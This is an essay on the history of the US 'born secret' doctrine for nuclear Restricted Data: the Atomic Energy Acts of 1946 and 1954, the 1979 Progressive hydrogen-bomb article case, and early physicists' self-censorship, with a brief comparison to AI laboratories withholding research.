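# Born-secret classification and the permanence of expert control over dangerous knowledge

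## What "born secret" means and how it became law

"Born secret", or "born classified", is a rule in United States law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, without an official having to read it first. The rule rests on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced it. Both laws call the information Restricted Data and define it so broadly that it covers nearly everything about nuclear weapons and the materials that fuel them. The government interprets the law as also covering information created by people who don't work for the government.

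A private citizen can work out something about nuclear weapons at home, but the law bars them from passing it to anyone without the authority to receive it. Richard Hewlett, then chief historian of the Department of Energy, wrote that the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme after the war, treated certain information as secret even when it arose "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home". His study is the appendix to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter on the history of these controls, adds that someone could create Restricted Data and then have no right to keep it because they lacked the necessary permission.

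The president sets the rules for ordinary military and diplomatic secrets by executive order. Unlike nuclear data, this information stays unclassified until an authorised official decides that it meets the order's definition of a secret. In 1967 comments that Hewlett quotes, the New York City Bar Association called nuclear data "born secret" and all other defence information "born free". President Carter's 1978 order also barred officials from classifying the product of private research unless the researcher had drawn on government secrets or the government had acquired a property interest in the work.

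One other statute, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, also applies to private ideas. It lets the government withhold a patent on an outsider's invention, and in 1980 the Department of Energy was sponsoring 76 secrecy orders on privately owned applications. But an agency head must first judge that disclosure would harm national security, and the Patent Office must then issue an order. Information can be Restricted Data without either step. Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer for an Energy Department contractor, said the words "born classified" give his profession "unanswerable authority".

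### The line Congress could not draw

The rule grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Physicists had voluntarily begun to withhold papers on nuclear fission in 1940. The Army later made the whole project secret, including its existence, and barely twenty officials had formal access to information from every part of it. After Hiroshima, much of the public wanted the "secret of the bomb" locked away. Many nuclear scientists worried instead that the Army's controls would continue into peacetime and stifle research. Enrico Fermi warned that without free research the United States would lose its scientific lead.

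A bill drafted in the War Department died after scientists opposed it. On 20 December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put free exchange of information first. Its section on "Dissemination of Information" divided knowledge into "basic scientific" information, which anyone could publish, and "related technical" information, which a new Atomic Energy Commission could restrict. Basic information meant theory and "all results capable of accomplishment", while technical information included the techniques for accomplishing them, so roughly, a scientist could publish that something could be done, but the Commission could keep the method secret.

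W. H. Davis told the Senate committee that basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Then, in January and February 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Secretary of War Robert Patterson testified that the Espionage Act did not clearly stop officials from talking unless the government could show subversive intent, and that it did not cover military information "discovered or developed by private persons".

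In April the committee rewrote the section. It changed the heading to "Control of Information", dropped the promise of free dissemination, and made the whole development of atomic energy subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". It also replaced the two categories with a single one, Restricted Data, which would stay secret until the Commission chose to release it. Hewlett calls this definition of Restricted Data the seed of the born-classified concept.

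Chance played a part in creating the born-secret category. In *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, the historian of science Benjamin Wilson (2021) writes that the category might never have existed had General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, not leaked word of the Canadian spy ring while the committee was at work. Wellerstein guessed in an interview with D'Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that about three people wrote, drafted and proofread the clause. The spy scare explains the committee's mood better than it explains the blanket definition, since a frightened committee could have stiffened the penalties and kept McMahon's two categories. The definition looks more like the work of people who had found no way to tell dangerous facts from harmless ones in advance, a difficulty that outlasted the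 scare.

Conservatives in the House thought even the revised bill was too soft. Their amendments would have required a unanimous Commission vote for every release and returned the programme to military control for five more years. Most failed, usually by small margins, and a motion to send the bill back to committee fell nine votes short. President Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946.

### What counts as Restricted Data

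Both Acts begin their definitions with the words "all data concerning". The rest of the wording differs a little, but the larger difference is in the test for releasing information.

| | Act of 1946 | Act of 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" | "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" |
| Materials | "production of fissionable material" | "production of special nuclear material" |
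| Energy | use of the material "in the production of power" | use of the material "in the production of energy" |
| Test for release | "without adversely affecting the common defense and security" | "without undue risk to the common defense and security" |

"Special nuclear material" means plutonium, certain enriched uranium and anything else the Commission puts on the list. Because the definition was so broad, someone had to review virtually every one of the hundreds of thousands of wartime documents the Commission inherited from the Army in January 1947 before the public could see it. More than a year passed before a substantial amount came out. In August 1948 the Commission lifted restrictions on mathematics, instruments and much physical and biological research, but scientists still could not work openly on uranium, plutonium or reactor development.

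Congress passed the 1954 Act because companies wanted to build power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. Under the 1946 test, any harm to defence was enough to refuse release. The 1954 test of "undue risk" lets officials decide how much risk is too much, so they can accept some risk for the benefits of publication. Congress also added "industrial progress" and "public understanding" to the reasons for spreading information, and required the Commission to review its secrets continuously.

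The 1954 bill came close to making much larger changes. Mary Cheh, a law professor at George Washington University, recounted the episode in a 1980 article that the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted. The bill's first version would have released Restricted Data automatically after three years unless the Commission found a specific reason to keep it secret. The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy then replaced that clause with one under which nothing would become Restricted Data until the Commission had classified it. That would have ended the born-secret rule. J. Lee Rankin, an assistant attorney general, objected that prosecutors in spying cases would then have to prove that the information had been properly classified, perhaps by putting secret classification guides into evidence. The committee went back to the 1946 wording.

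### Who may see it and who may release it

Only people with a security clearance, granted after a background check, may see Restricted Data. The 1946 Act required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of the Atomic Energy Commission's employees and of anyone who would get access through a contract or licence. The 1954 Act moved most of these checks to the Civil Service Commission, kept the FBI for cases of doubtful loyalty, and let the Atomic Energy Commission match the depth of the check to the sensitivity of the material. Private firms could now apply for access, so clearances spread to a growing number of workers with no direct link to defence.

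Under the need-to-know rule, even a person with clearance sees only what the job requires, or as Groves put it, "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". Groves enforced the rule strictly, but *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* traces it to the civilian scientists who organised war research before the Army took charge, and who wanted to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. The physicist Leo Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that the rule had kept American scientists from realising in 1940 that a bomb was practicable, and that they later broke it on purpose to get their work done. Szilard was a critic of the system, but the secretary of the civilian research committee also conceded afterwards that so rigid a rule had not been necessary.

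Only the government can declassify information, or officially decide that it is no longer secret. The Commission held that power until its abolition in 1975, and the Department of Energy holds it now. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the director of the Department's Office of Classification decides whether new information is Restricted Data, and a second director, responsible for security, decides what to declassify. Until the first director decides, any information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as classified. The Defense Department shares the decision to declassify information that mainly concerns the military use of weapons. Some of that military information is labeled Formerly Restricted Data, a misleading name because the information is still secret.

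The regulation also bars these officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or to spare anyone embarrassment, and the director may not classify information when the need for secrecy is in significant doubt. Unauthorised publication does not by itself declassify anything. People with access must not confirm what they read in the open press or comment on its accuracy, so an outsider who publishes a mistake cannot expect them to correct it.

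The 1946 Act allowed life imprisonment or death for some violations, according to Harold Relyea's *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy*. The espionage provisions apply to anyone who meant to injure the United States, or had reason to believe that disclosure would injure it or help a foreign power. In 1954 Congress added lesser offences for current and former government employees who pass Restricted Data to people with no right to it. Jerome Luntz, editor of the trade magazine *Nucleonics*, noted that the proposed fine was only $2,500 and predicted that the real effect would be "an atmosphere of intimidation and harassment".

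The Act lets the government seek an injunction, a court order forbidding an action, before any offence occurs. An injunction against publishing is called a prior restraint. The government has sued an unwilling private party over Restricted Data only once, in its 1979 case against *The Progressive* magazine.

### Private authors

Before that lawsuit, a request from the Commission had usually been enough to keep material out of print. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. The matter never went to court, so no judge decided whether the Act gave the Commission any power over the article.

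Bethe had worked on the wartime bomb, so the episode is a poor test of the rule for complete outsiders. The Federation of American Scientists, in its review of Wellerstein's book, reports Bethe's view that the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved no secrets but that with the hydrogen bomb "we have a real secret to protect". The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* regularly criticized official secrecy, but it kept quiet about the hydrogen bomb in the same decade. Wellerstein told D'Agostino this was because its editors knew they could always publish later but could never take a publication back. Such voluntary silence is evidence that some outsiders accepted the danger as real, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they accepted the law.

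A regulation published on 31 December 1997, usually called the 1998 rule, was the first to specify who may apply the born-secret rule to a private person's work. It requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to make the decision "personally and in writing" and forbids them to delegate it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). A Secretary first used the power on 26 June 2001, for a laser process for separating isotopes, and the Federation of American Scientists still counted that as the latest use in 2021.

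The Department kept the requirement when it rewrote the whole regulation in December 2018, and the requirement still appeared in two places in the Code of Federal Regulations as of 9 July 2026. Under the regulation, the Department must also announce each such decision, without details, in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The regulation's future is less certain, because in May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* set out to attach conditional expiry dates to a long list of regulations, including this one. The Department undertook to withdraw that direct rule and issue a proposed rule instead, a slower process, if it received significant objections. If the regulation lapsed, the born-secret rule would survive because it is in the statute, but private authors would lose the guarantee that a cabinet officer or the deputy must sign such decisions.

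That guarantee fits the statute awkwardly, because if information is secret by definition, the Secretary has nothing to decide. People inside the system can rely on the presumption that new information is classified until an official rules on it. The regulation leaves unclear the legal position of a private author who has heard nothing from the Department.

### Whether Congress meant it

Hewlett found that Congress in 1946 plainly preferred tight control to free circulation, but he found no decision to make private ideas secret. The Commission and its staff almost never used the words "born classified", but they adopted the concept as a working assumption because the definition covered "all data" and nobody had written in an exception.

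In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark advised the Commission that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant the Act to cover private work as well, but that applying it to such work was "not lacking in difficulties". He suggested that an amendment could remove the doubt, perhaps by adding the words "whatever the source of origin". The Commission passed his letter to the Joint Committee, and nothing further happened. Through the 1950s the Commission avoided the problem by keeping all work on Restricted Data under contracts or access agreements, so that the information always originated on its own premises or under its own terms.

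Private interest in uranium enrichment made that harder to sustain. In 1964 the Commission's staff drafted a regulation that claimed authority over information created by any person, including people who had never taken part in government atomic work. Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, argued that controlling private ideas would have been a drastic step, and that Congress would have mentioned it if it had meant to take it. Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer, conceded that Barrett's points had "substantial merit" but replied that everyone in 1946 had wanted to protect the secret of the bomb, and that the Act should be read in that light. After a series of meetings, Justice officials let the proposal go forward on the condition that the Commission remove the references to criminal penalties.

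When the Commission published the draft in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called the statutory basis "fragile support" for such a limit on private rights and thought the regulation unconstitutional. The American Civil Liberties Union objected to it as a prior restraint. The staff revised the text repeatedly, as critics found the definitions vague and colleagues complained that sharper ones left loopholes. In January 1969 the commissioners, still unconvinced, sent the legal questions out for more study, and the regulation never took effect. The Commission went back to negotiating no-cost contracts with companies whose research came too close to classified work.

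Cheh, more sceptical than the Commission's lawyers, concluded from the same record that if Congress did intend to control private information, it did so very ambiguously. She also found that the members who debated the 1954 Act spoke as though Restricted Data always belonged to the government. In the hearings that year, Representative Durham asked whether a physicist who had never seen a classified document could write a newspaper article that counted as classified. This seemed possible to him and worried him. The dean of the University of Michigan Law School submitted a similar question in writing, but the committee never answered it.

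There is little evidence that Congress meant automatic secrecy to cover private ideas, though there is more than the words "all data". Patterson's complaint about information developed by private persons went to the committee that wrote the definition. The 1954 committee tried the alternative, then returned to automatic secrecy to help prosecutors in spying cases, with little thought for private authors. Congress thus knowingly chose automatic secrecy but left unsettled whether it covered private ideas. The 2018 regulation still uses the 1954 wording to define Restricted Data.

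The Acts did settle who would hold the knowledge. They limited it to insiders with clearance and a need to know. The declared purpose was to keep a terrible weapon from spreading, but secrecy can also suit insiders for other reasons. General Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, recalled telling the Secretary of the Air Force in 1950 that a high degree of secrecy was "essential to avoid interference with any such command", and *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* takes this as a hint that Groves's controls were not only about national security. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that people assume too much is secret for them to follow, even where a great deal is in print, and so they leave nuclear policy to those with access.

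Any organisation that withholds knowledge because others could use it to do harm, such as a weapons agency or an AI laboratory, puts outsiders in some version of this position. This raises the question of whether outsiders can assess the insiders and replace them if they judge them unfit.

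## The Progressive case of 1979

*The Progressive* is a political monthly from Madison, Wisconsin, which then had a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, for an article on government secrecy. Morland was an Air Force veteran who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses and had no security clearance. According to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), he spent six months reading, interviewing Department of Energy officials, visiting weapons plants and museums, and studying the *Congressional Record*. The book is by Alexander DeVolpi, Gerald Marsh, Theodore Postol and George Stanford, who were physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, which was government-funded but did not design weapons. They later helped the magazine in court, so they are not neutral witnesses, though they also criticized the article.

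In February 1979 Samuel Day, the managing editor, sent the four of them Morland's draft about the hydrogen bomb. They found serious technical errors in it and a couple of plausible ideas that had not occurred to them. They could not tell how closely it matched a real weapon, because none of them had secret knowledge of the subject. They agreed that any well-qualified research group would reach the same ideas, and that building anything from them would take a large, technically advanced nation and billions of dollars. They also thought Morland could argue against secrecy with much less technical detail. Stanford warned Day that publication might remove some of the bomb's mystique and set off research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Day thought that removing the mystique was one of the main reasons to publish. He believed the mystique did not deter governments able to build the bomb,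 and that its real effect was to keep the public out of decisions about the arms race.

The Department of Energy had the article before the magazine sent it. A graduate student with a review copy gave it to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who telephoned the magazine to urge it not to publish. When the editors refused, Rathjens passed the draft to the Department and told the editors he had done so. The editors then submitted their final version. It arrived on 27 February according to Judge Robert Warren's decision in the case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), although DeVolpi and colleagues put it in early March. Day's covering letter asked the Department to verify the article's technical accuracy, but an honest reply would have told outsiders which parts were right.

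The Department's director of classification and its assistant secretary for defence programmes, Duane Sewell, decided that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data. No rule yet required the Secretary of Energy to make such a decision personally. On 1 March the Department's general counsel telephoned the editors and asked them not to publish. On 2 March Sewell met them and offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine's lawyer replied on 7 March that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. The government sued the next day. On 9 March the first judge assigned to the case disqualified himself, and Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, heard both sides and issued a temporary restraining order.

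James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, spent part of the following day calling editors at four large newspapers to calm them and to prevent publication elsewhere. The editor at the *Los Angeles Times* asked whether he was acting because of the precedent or the article itself. Schlesinger answered, "Both. Either would be sufficient."

Because the lawsuit rested on the born-secret rule, the government did not have to show that Morland had obtained anything through a leak, as James Goodale noted in *'Born Classified'* (1979), a *New York Law Journal* column published three days before the main ruling. The government still had to show that the magazine would publish with the state of mind the Act describes.

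### Judge Warren's reasoning

Warren heard argument on 26 March and granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would hold until a full trial. He began with the First Amendment, writing that any prior restraint comes to court under a heavy presumption that it is unconstitutional. He found one narrow exception in *Near v. Minnesota*, a 1931 decision in which the Supreme Court said that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of soldiers.

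Warren had to decide whether the article contained anything new. Morland and the magazine said that every fact in it was already public. The government replied that some were not, and that even if they were, it could classify public information once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something dangerous. Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in print. He also thought it mattered that Morland had known which questions to ask and which scattered facts were important. A reader without that skill could learn from the article what he could not have learned from the open literature alone.

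Warren did not think the article was enough to let someone build a hydrogen bomb. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, since the work takes a large industry and many gifted scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized nation avoid some failed approaches. Only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the ideas were harder to discover than the magazine claimed. He answered the argument that other countries would eventually work them out by saying that a delay could matter a great deal with a weapon of this kind.

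The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop two newspapers from printing a classified history of American decisions in Vietnam. Warren said that case was different because the history described events between three and twenty years old, the government had offered no convincing account of harm beyond embarrassment, and it had lacked a specific statute like the Atomic Energy Act to rely on. He read the Act's words "communicates, transmits or discloses" as covering a magazine, and found the statute neither vague nor too broad as applied to this article. He did not discuss whether Congress had meant the definition to reach private work, a question that had troubled the Atomic Energy Commission's lawyers for two decades.

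Morland and Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said that citizens needed the information to form opinions about nuclear weapons. Warren found "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details for that debate. The Argonne physicists had told the magazine much the same in February, which supports Warren's view. But one of the article's main claims was that an outsider could work out the government's most closely guarded secret, and Morland could hardly have supported that claim without including what he had worked out.

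Warren decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk" between two possible mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights". If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He reasoned that people can overthrow a censor, repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error, but cannot correct an error that kills them. He concluded that publishing the technical passages was comparable to publishing troop movements in wartime.

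Warren's formal findings are stronger than his reasoning supports. He wrote in his opinion that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized nation move faster toward a hydrogen bomb. Two days later, he signed findings that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage". He needed the stronger wording because it follows the test that two Supreme Court justices had set in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case. DeVolpi and colleagues argued that the government never met that test. Warren's disparity of risk explains why a small chance of catastrophe might justify a restraint, but the test requires near certainty.

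Warren also held that the threatened harm would have justified an injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act. The case is therefore a less direct test of the born-secret rule than its reputation suggests. Warren found that the article contained something new and that publishing it would do damage, so his decision does not show what a court would do with private work that fits the Act's definition but threatens no one.

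### What the experts swore

The government's best-known scientific witness was Hans Bethe. The Atomic Energy Commission had censored his own article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Bethe swore that sizeable portions of Morland's text should be Restricted Data because they correctly described the essentials of the weapon, despite some technical errors. He also swore that the concepts "are not expressed or revealed in the public literature" and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew them.

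The magazine printed extracts from both sides' affidavits in its May 1979 issue as *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, swore that he personally reviewed everything public about such weapons. A government-side statement, apparently also his, said the writer was certain he would have noticed if Morland's information had ever come out before. The Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy swore that publication would hasten the spread of the weapon. One of the government's official witnesses admitted having no scientific training and being unable to judge the article, and relied on the other affidavits.

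Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who had once had extensive responsibility for designing hydrogen bombs, was the strongest witness for the defence, since he knew the secrets and still saw no reason to stop the article. The nuclear physicist Jack Rosengren had said in an affidavit that Morland described the basic concepts and certain features of American weapons. Kidder called this misleading and partly wrong. Postol swore that a competent physicist could find the ideas in published sources, including an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. DeVolpi, Marsh and Stanford swore jointly that an independent technical panel might well conclude that many competent scientists, in America or abroad, could reach similar results from public documents.

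One defence affidavit argued that people who work with classified information may find it hard to judge what others can deduce without it. Without it, though, the Argonne physicists had been unable to say in February whether Morland's account was correct. The government's experts were better placed to judge whether the article was accurate, and independent physicists to judge how easily someone else could have arrived at it. Warren needed sound answers to both questions and had to assemble them himself from the opposing parties' statements.

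### Who could read the evidence

A protective order of 14 March governed the sensitive filings. The government kept one of Postol's affidavits, and a large part of one of Kidder's, in the court's secret file. DeVolpi and Marsh received security clearances so that they could assist the defence, and the Department and Argonne made special arrangements to store secret documents for them. Before the hearing of 26 March, the Justice Department denied clearances to three other physicists who had signed affidavits for the magazine, and two more refused on principle to be cleared. According to the magazine, none of these five could legally read the article whose publication they were defending. DeVolpi and colleagues complained that many people who filed affidavits or made public statements had not read the article, and that many who had read it could not evaluate it.

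The American Civil Liberties Union suggested that the court appoint its own panel of experts. Warren declined, on the ground that a panel "would merely proliferate the opinions of experts arrayed on both sides". This is a weak reason, because experts who answer to the court and can read everything are in a different position from experts chosen by the parties. Warren wrote that the affidavits proved that wise and patriotic people could hold opposite opinions on the issues. The *New York Times* was fairly sympathetic to the restraining order at first, but after the ruling it wrote that he had yielded to distinguished government witnesses whom he felt too ignorant to dispute.

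On the morning of 26 March Warren offered the parties a different panel, made up of five mediators. The Federation of American Scientists, an association with many Nobel laureates among its members, had urged the court to give the parties every chance to settle. Each side would nominate two senior weapons scientists and two media representatives. Warren would choose two people from each category and find a respected lawyer or retired judge to chair the group. All five would need clearance, and they would have ten days to work on the specific deletions in dispute. If either side refused by two o'clock that afternoon, he would issue the injunction.

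The newspaper report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* describes the offer as a last-minute plea for voluntary censorship, and it failed. The magazine had little to gain from it, because the mediators would have bargained over which passages to cut and Warren had already announced that he would stop the article if the bargaining failed. Still, the plan would have required journalists and scientists chosen by the magazine to examine the secret material and form a view of it, and nothing else in the case came as close to that.

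### The letters Warren never saw

The two leading experts argued more fully by post. Kidder believed that Bethe had signed his affidavit without all the relevant information, and on 3 April he wrote to him with eight exhibits. *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002) contains the ten letters that followed. Defence lawyers saw some of them, but nobody submitted them to the court. Four of the documents were secret until 2001. Bethe could read the secret letters only when he visited a government site, because Cornell, where he worked, had no facility for classified mail.

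Kidder argued that since 1976 journals, conference talks and an encyclopedia had together given away the principle the government was trying to protect. In one exhibit, a secret 1977 letter, Livermore's own classification officer reported that scientists in Germany, and probably Japan and Canada, already understood a closely related idea, and questioned whether staying silent was the best policy. Bethe replied that his opinion was "entirely unchanged". He thought a foreigner would have to be very astute to put the published pieces together, and that the most creative scientists did not usually read that kind of journal. He pointed out that the French had taken ten years to get from their first atomic test to the hydrogen bomb. He worried most about countries with competent scientists and some industry, such as South Africa and Argentina, to which Morland's article would hand the main idea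 "on a platter".

Kidder answered that a government serious about the weapon would have a capable team search the literature thoroughly. If the secret was as vital as three cabinet secretaries had sworn, he wrote, one could not assume that other nations would search for it amateurishly. He also expected the objection that publication would interest new countries in the weapon, but thought the government had already undermined it. By swearing publicly that Morland was largely right, the government had told the world that a man with an undergraduate degree in economics had found the secret. Bethe agreed that they differed over whether anyone would put the published pieces together, and that the publicity was itself an incentive. But he feared that a government that had decided against nuclear weapons altogether might change its mind if the hydrogen bomb looked feasible. Kidder replied in June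 that such a government would have to carry out a series of nuclear tests, and that the risk of sanctions or even military action would influence it far more than Morland's article.

Bethe did not accept that the leak was complete. He called the 1977 letter evidence of "a slow leak rather than a blow-out", and in June he wrote that he believed in defence in depth and wanted to keep the first line, the secrecy of the principle, as long as it was feasible. His last note, handwritten some time after 25 July, conceded that Kidder was right about two of the exhibits, an article in *Science* and the encyclopedia entry. Kidder took this as an admission that the secret had been public for years, but Bethe had granted only two specific points from Kidder's preceding letter, that the *Science* article cited a Soviet paper describing the idea and that the encyclopedia's diagrams contained information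 that the government's own guide classified as secret. This weakened Bethe's sworn statement about the public literature, but he did not say that publishing Morland's article would be harmless.

### Two reports on an open shelf

Soon after the ruling, the defence found much stronger evidence. The government had declassified two weapons reports by mistake, and for several years anyone had been able to read them in the open section of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. On 11 June the two sides agreed in writing that one of the reports revealed everything the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and he heard arguments in a closed session the next day.

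Warren refused on 15 June. His second opinion relied on a 1975 appeals court decision that classified information is not in the public domain "unless there has been official disclosure of it". Because officials had released the reports by mistake and removed them from the shelves when they discovered the error, he held that the information had never legally become public. He could not determine whether foreign scientists or agents had read the reports. He dismissed recent newspaper and magazine articles on the subject as speculation, much less detailed than Morland's article.

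In March, Warren had found that a correct description was "nowhere in the public domain", and that finding supported his conclusion that publication would do irreparable harm. By June the government had agreed that such a description had been on a public shelf for years. Calling the release a mistake may settle who has the right to publish the description, but the harm depended on whether another country already had it. The 1975 decision also fits awkwardly, because it distinguished rumour from information that officials had released, and these were official reports that officials had released.

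*United States v. Progressive Inc*, an article by the communication scholar Richard Parker in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, reports that the judge's response to the magazine's request was itself classified and that the defendants could not get permission to read it. Parker presumably means a fuller, secret version, since the published law reports include an opinion of 15 June.

### The appeal and Hansen's letter

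The magazine then tried to speed up its appeal. On 21 June a judge of the federal appeals court in Chicago denied part of the request, leaving the hearing set for 10 September. On 2 July the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Morland v. Sprecher* (1979), declined to order a faster schedule. The Court said the magazine had waited too long to argue that a prior restraint required speed, and had taken nearly three months to prepare its brief, on a schedule it had not objected to. The defendants were thus partly responsible for the length of what DeVolpi and colleagues call the longest restraint in American history.

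The secret meanwhile became harder to keep. The Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government's public affidavits had confirmed Morland's description, a confirmation no one could have found in open sources. Glenn's committee sent the letter to the Department of Energy for comment, and the Department classified it. *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed it anyway. Most newspapers that had hesitated in March had come to support the magazine, and in May the board of the American Society of Newspaper Editors voted unanimously to support the appeal, without taking a view on the article's merits.

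By the time three appeals judges heard the case on 13 September, the government had also begun to argue that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. The *Chicago Tribune* objected that in a technological age many of the most serious public questions depend on technical disputes.

Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, brought the case to an end. He had run a contest for amateur hydrogen bomb designs, sending the entries to the Department of Energy for clearance. The first design it classified would win. Hansen had not seen Morland's article, but he wrote his own description from his reading and material people had sent him, and included it in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. He wanted to show how much an amateur could deduce, and to ask why the government had not prosecuted prominent insiders who, he claimed, had revealed secrets. The Department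 classified the letter and obtained a restraining order against *The Daily Californian*, but the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September.

The government then dropped its case, saying Hansen's letter had exposed the information it was trying to protect. The appeals court vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. Knoll told The Harvard Crimson (*Government Gives Up Efforts to Suppress*) that the case had cost the magazine $150,000 in legal fees, with more bills to come, and called the financial effect "catastrophic".

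The case also had consequences for some of the magazine's expert witnesses. Within days, newspapers reported a criminal inquiry into whether government scientists, allegedly including some at Argonne and Livermore, had leaked secrets to people writing about the bomb. DeVolpi and Marsh, who had clearance to compare the government's secret briefs with Hansen's letter, could not find the similarities that officials claimed to see. On 4 September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

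### What the dismissal left undecided

The appeals judges never ruled, and no higher court has said whether Congress meant Restricted Data to include what private people work out for themselves, or whether the Constitution would allow that. The appeals court also did not review the government's claim that a writer can create a secret by combining public facts, or Warren's view that mistaken declassification does not make information public. The government decided not to prosecute, so the Act's criminal penalties remained untested against a publisher.

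DeVolpi and colleagues concluded that Hansen's letter had let the government drop the case with the born-secret reading of the Act intact. They thought the government might have seen the case as a chance to settle the question in its favour, and that it had exaggerated the danger to do so. They wanted to reform classification, not abolish it. The magazine has held to its original view, and its publisher, Norman Stockwell, has described the case as an important battle for freedom of the press. Morland later wrote in the *Cardozo Law Review* that the doctrine amounted to a permanent gag order on nuclear ideas, according to the entry *Born secret* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

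The House Committee on Government Operations examined atomic secrecy for nine months in 1980 but withheld judgment on the lawsuit because it had not finished collecting the facts. It promised a further report.

Writers disagree about how much weight Warren's ruling still has. Anthony Lewis of the *New York Times* warned in September 1979 that six months of actual prior restraint would remain "a dangerous precedent ready for use" by other administrations. Parker writes that the opinion still provides precedent for judges deciding classification cases. Strictly, it is not precedent, because a trial judge's opinion binds no other court and the injunction is no longer in force. But it is the only judicial reasoning on whether the Act can stop a private author from publishing, so a government lawyer in a new case would certainly cite it, and a judge with a few days to decide would find little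 other guidance.

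## The case for withholding dangerous knowledge

Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" is one version of an argument that does not depend on a statute and that AI laboratories now make about their own research. Defenders of hazard-based secrecy, the withholding of information because of the harm others could do with it, start from the fact that nobody can take a publication back, which is also why the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* kept quiet about the hydrogen bomb. It also takes very few readers to do the harm. Almost everyone who bought *The Progressive* was harmless, but the government was worried about a handful of states with competent physicists and some industry.

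Secrecy can be worth keeping for a while even if it eventually fails. Warren pointed to Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which came into service too late to make much difference to the Second World War. He also cited an article submitted to the court about French physicists in the late 1930s whose equation for a chain reaction did not fully account for neutrons from one fission causing further fissions. The mistake looks elementary now, but according to the article no nuclear physicist noticed it for about a year. A hint from someone who already understood the problem could have saved them that year.

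### The physicists' own censorship

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium could split. He patented his ideas, since a patent was the only control a scientist then had over the use of his work, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs the episode from private papers and interviews, and quotes Szilard's prediction that people would think it too early to act until it was too late.

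Szilard was in New York by January 1939, when he heard that German chemists had split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to help keep the subject secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and to Szilard meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions. By mid-March their experiments had shown that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction requires, and German troops had just occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy but said he would accept the majority's wish, and he asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers.

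At the end of March Szilard's friends cabled a plan to Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would hold them back. Copies would go privately to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington had agreed or soon would, but Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now". His group believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. They feared losing credit for their discoveries, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that anyone could keep the private copies out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

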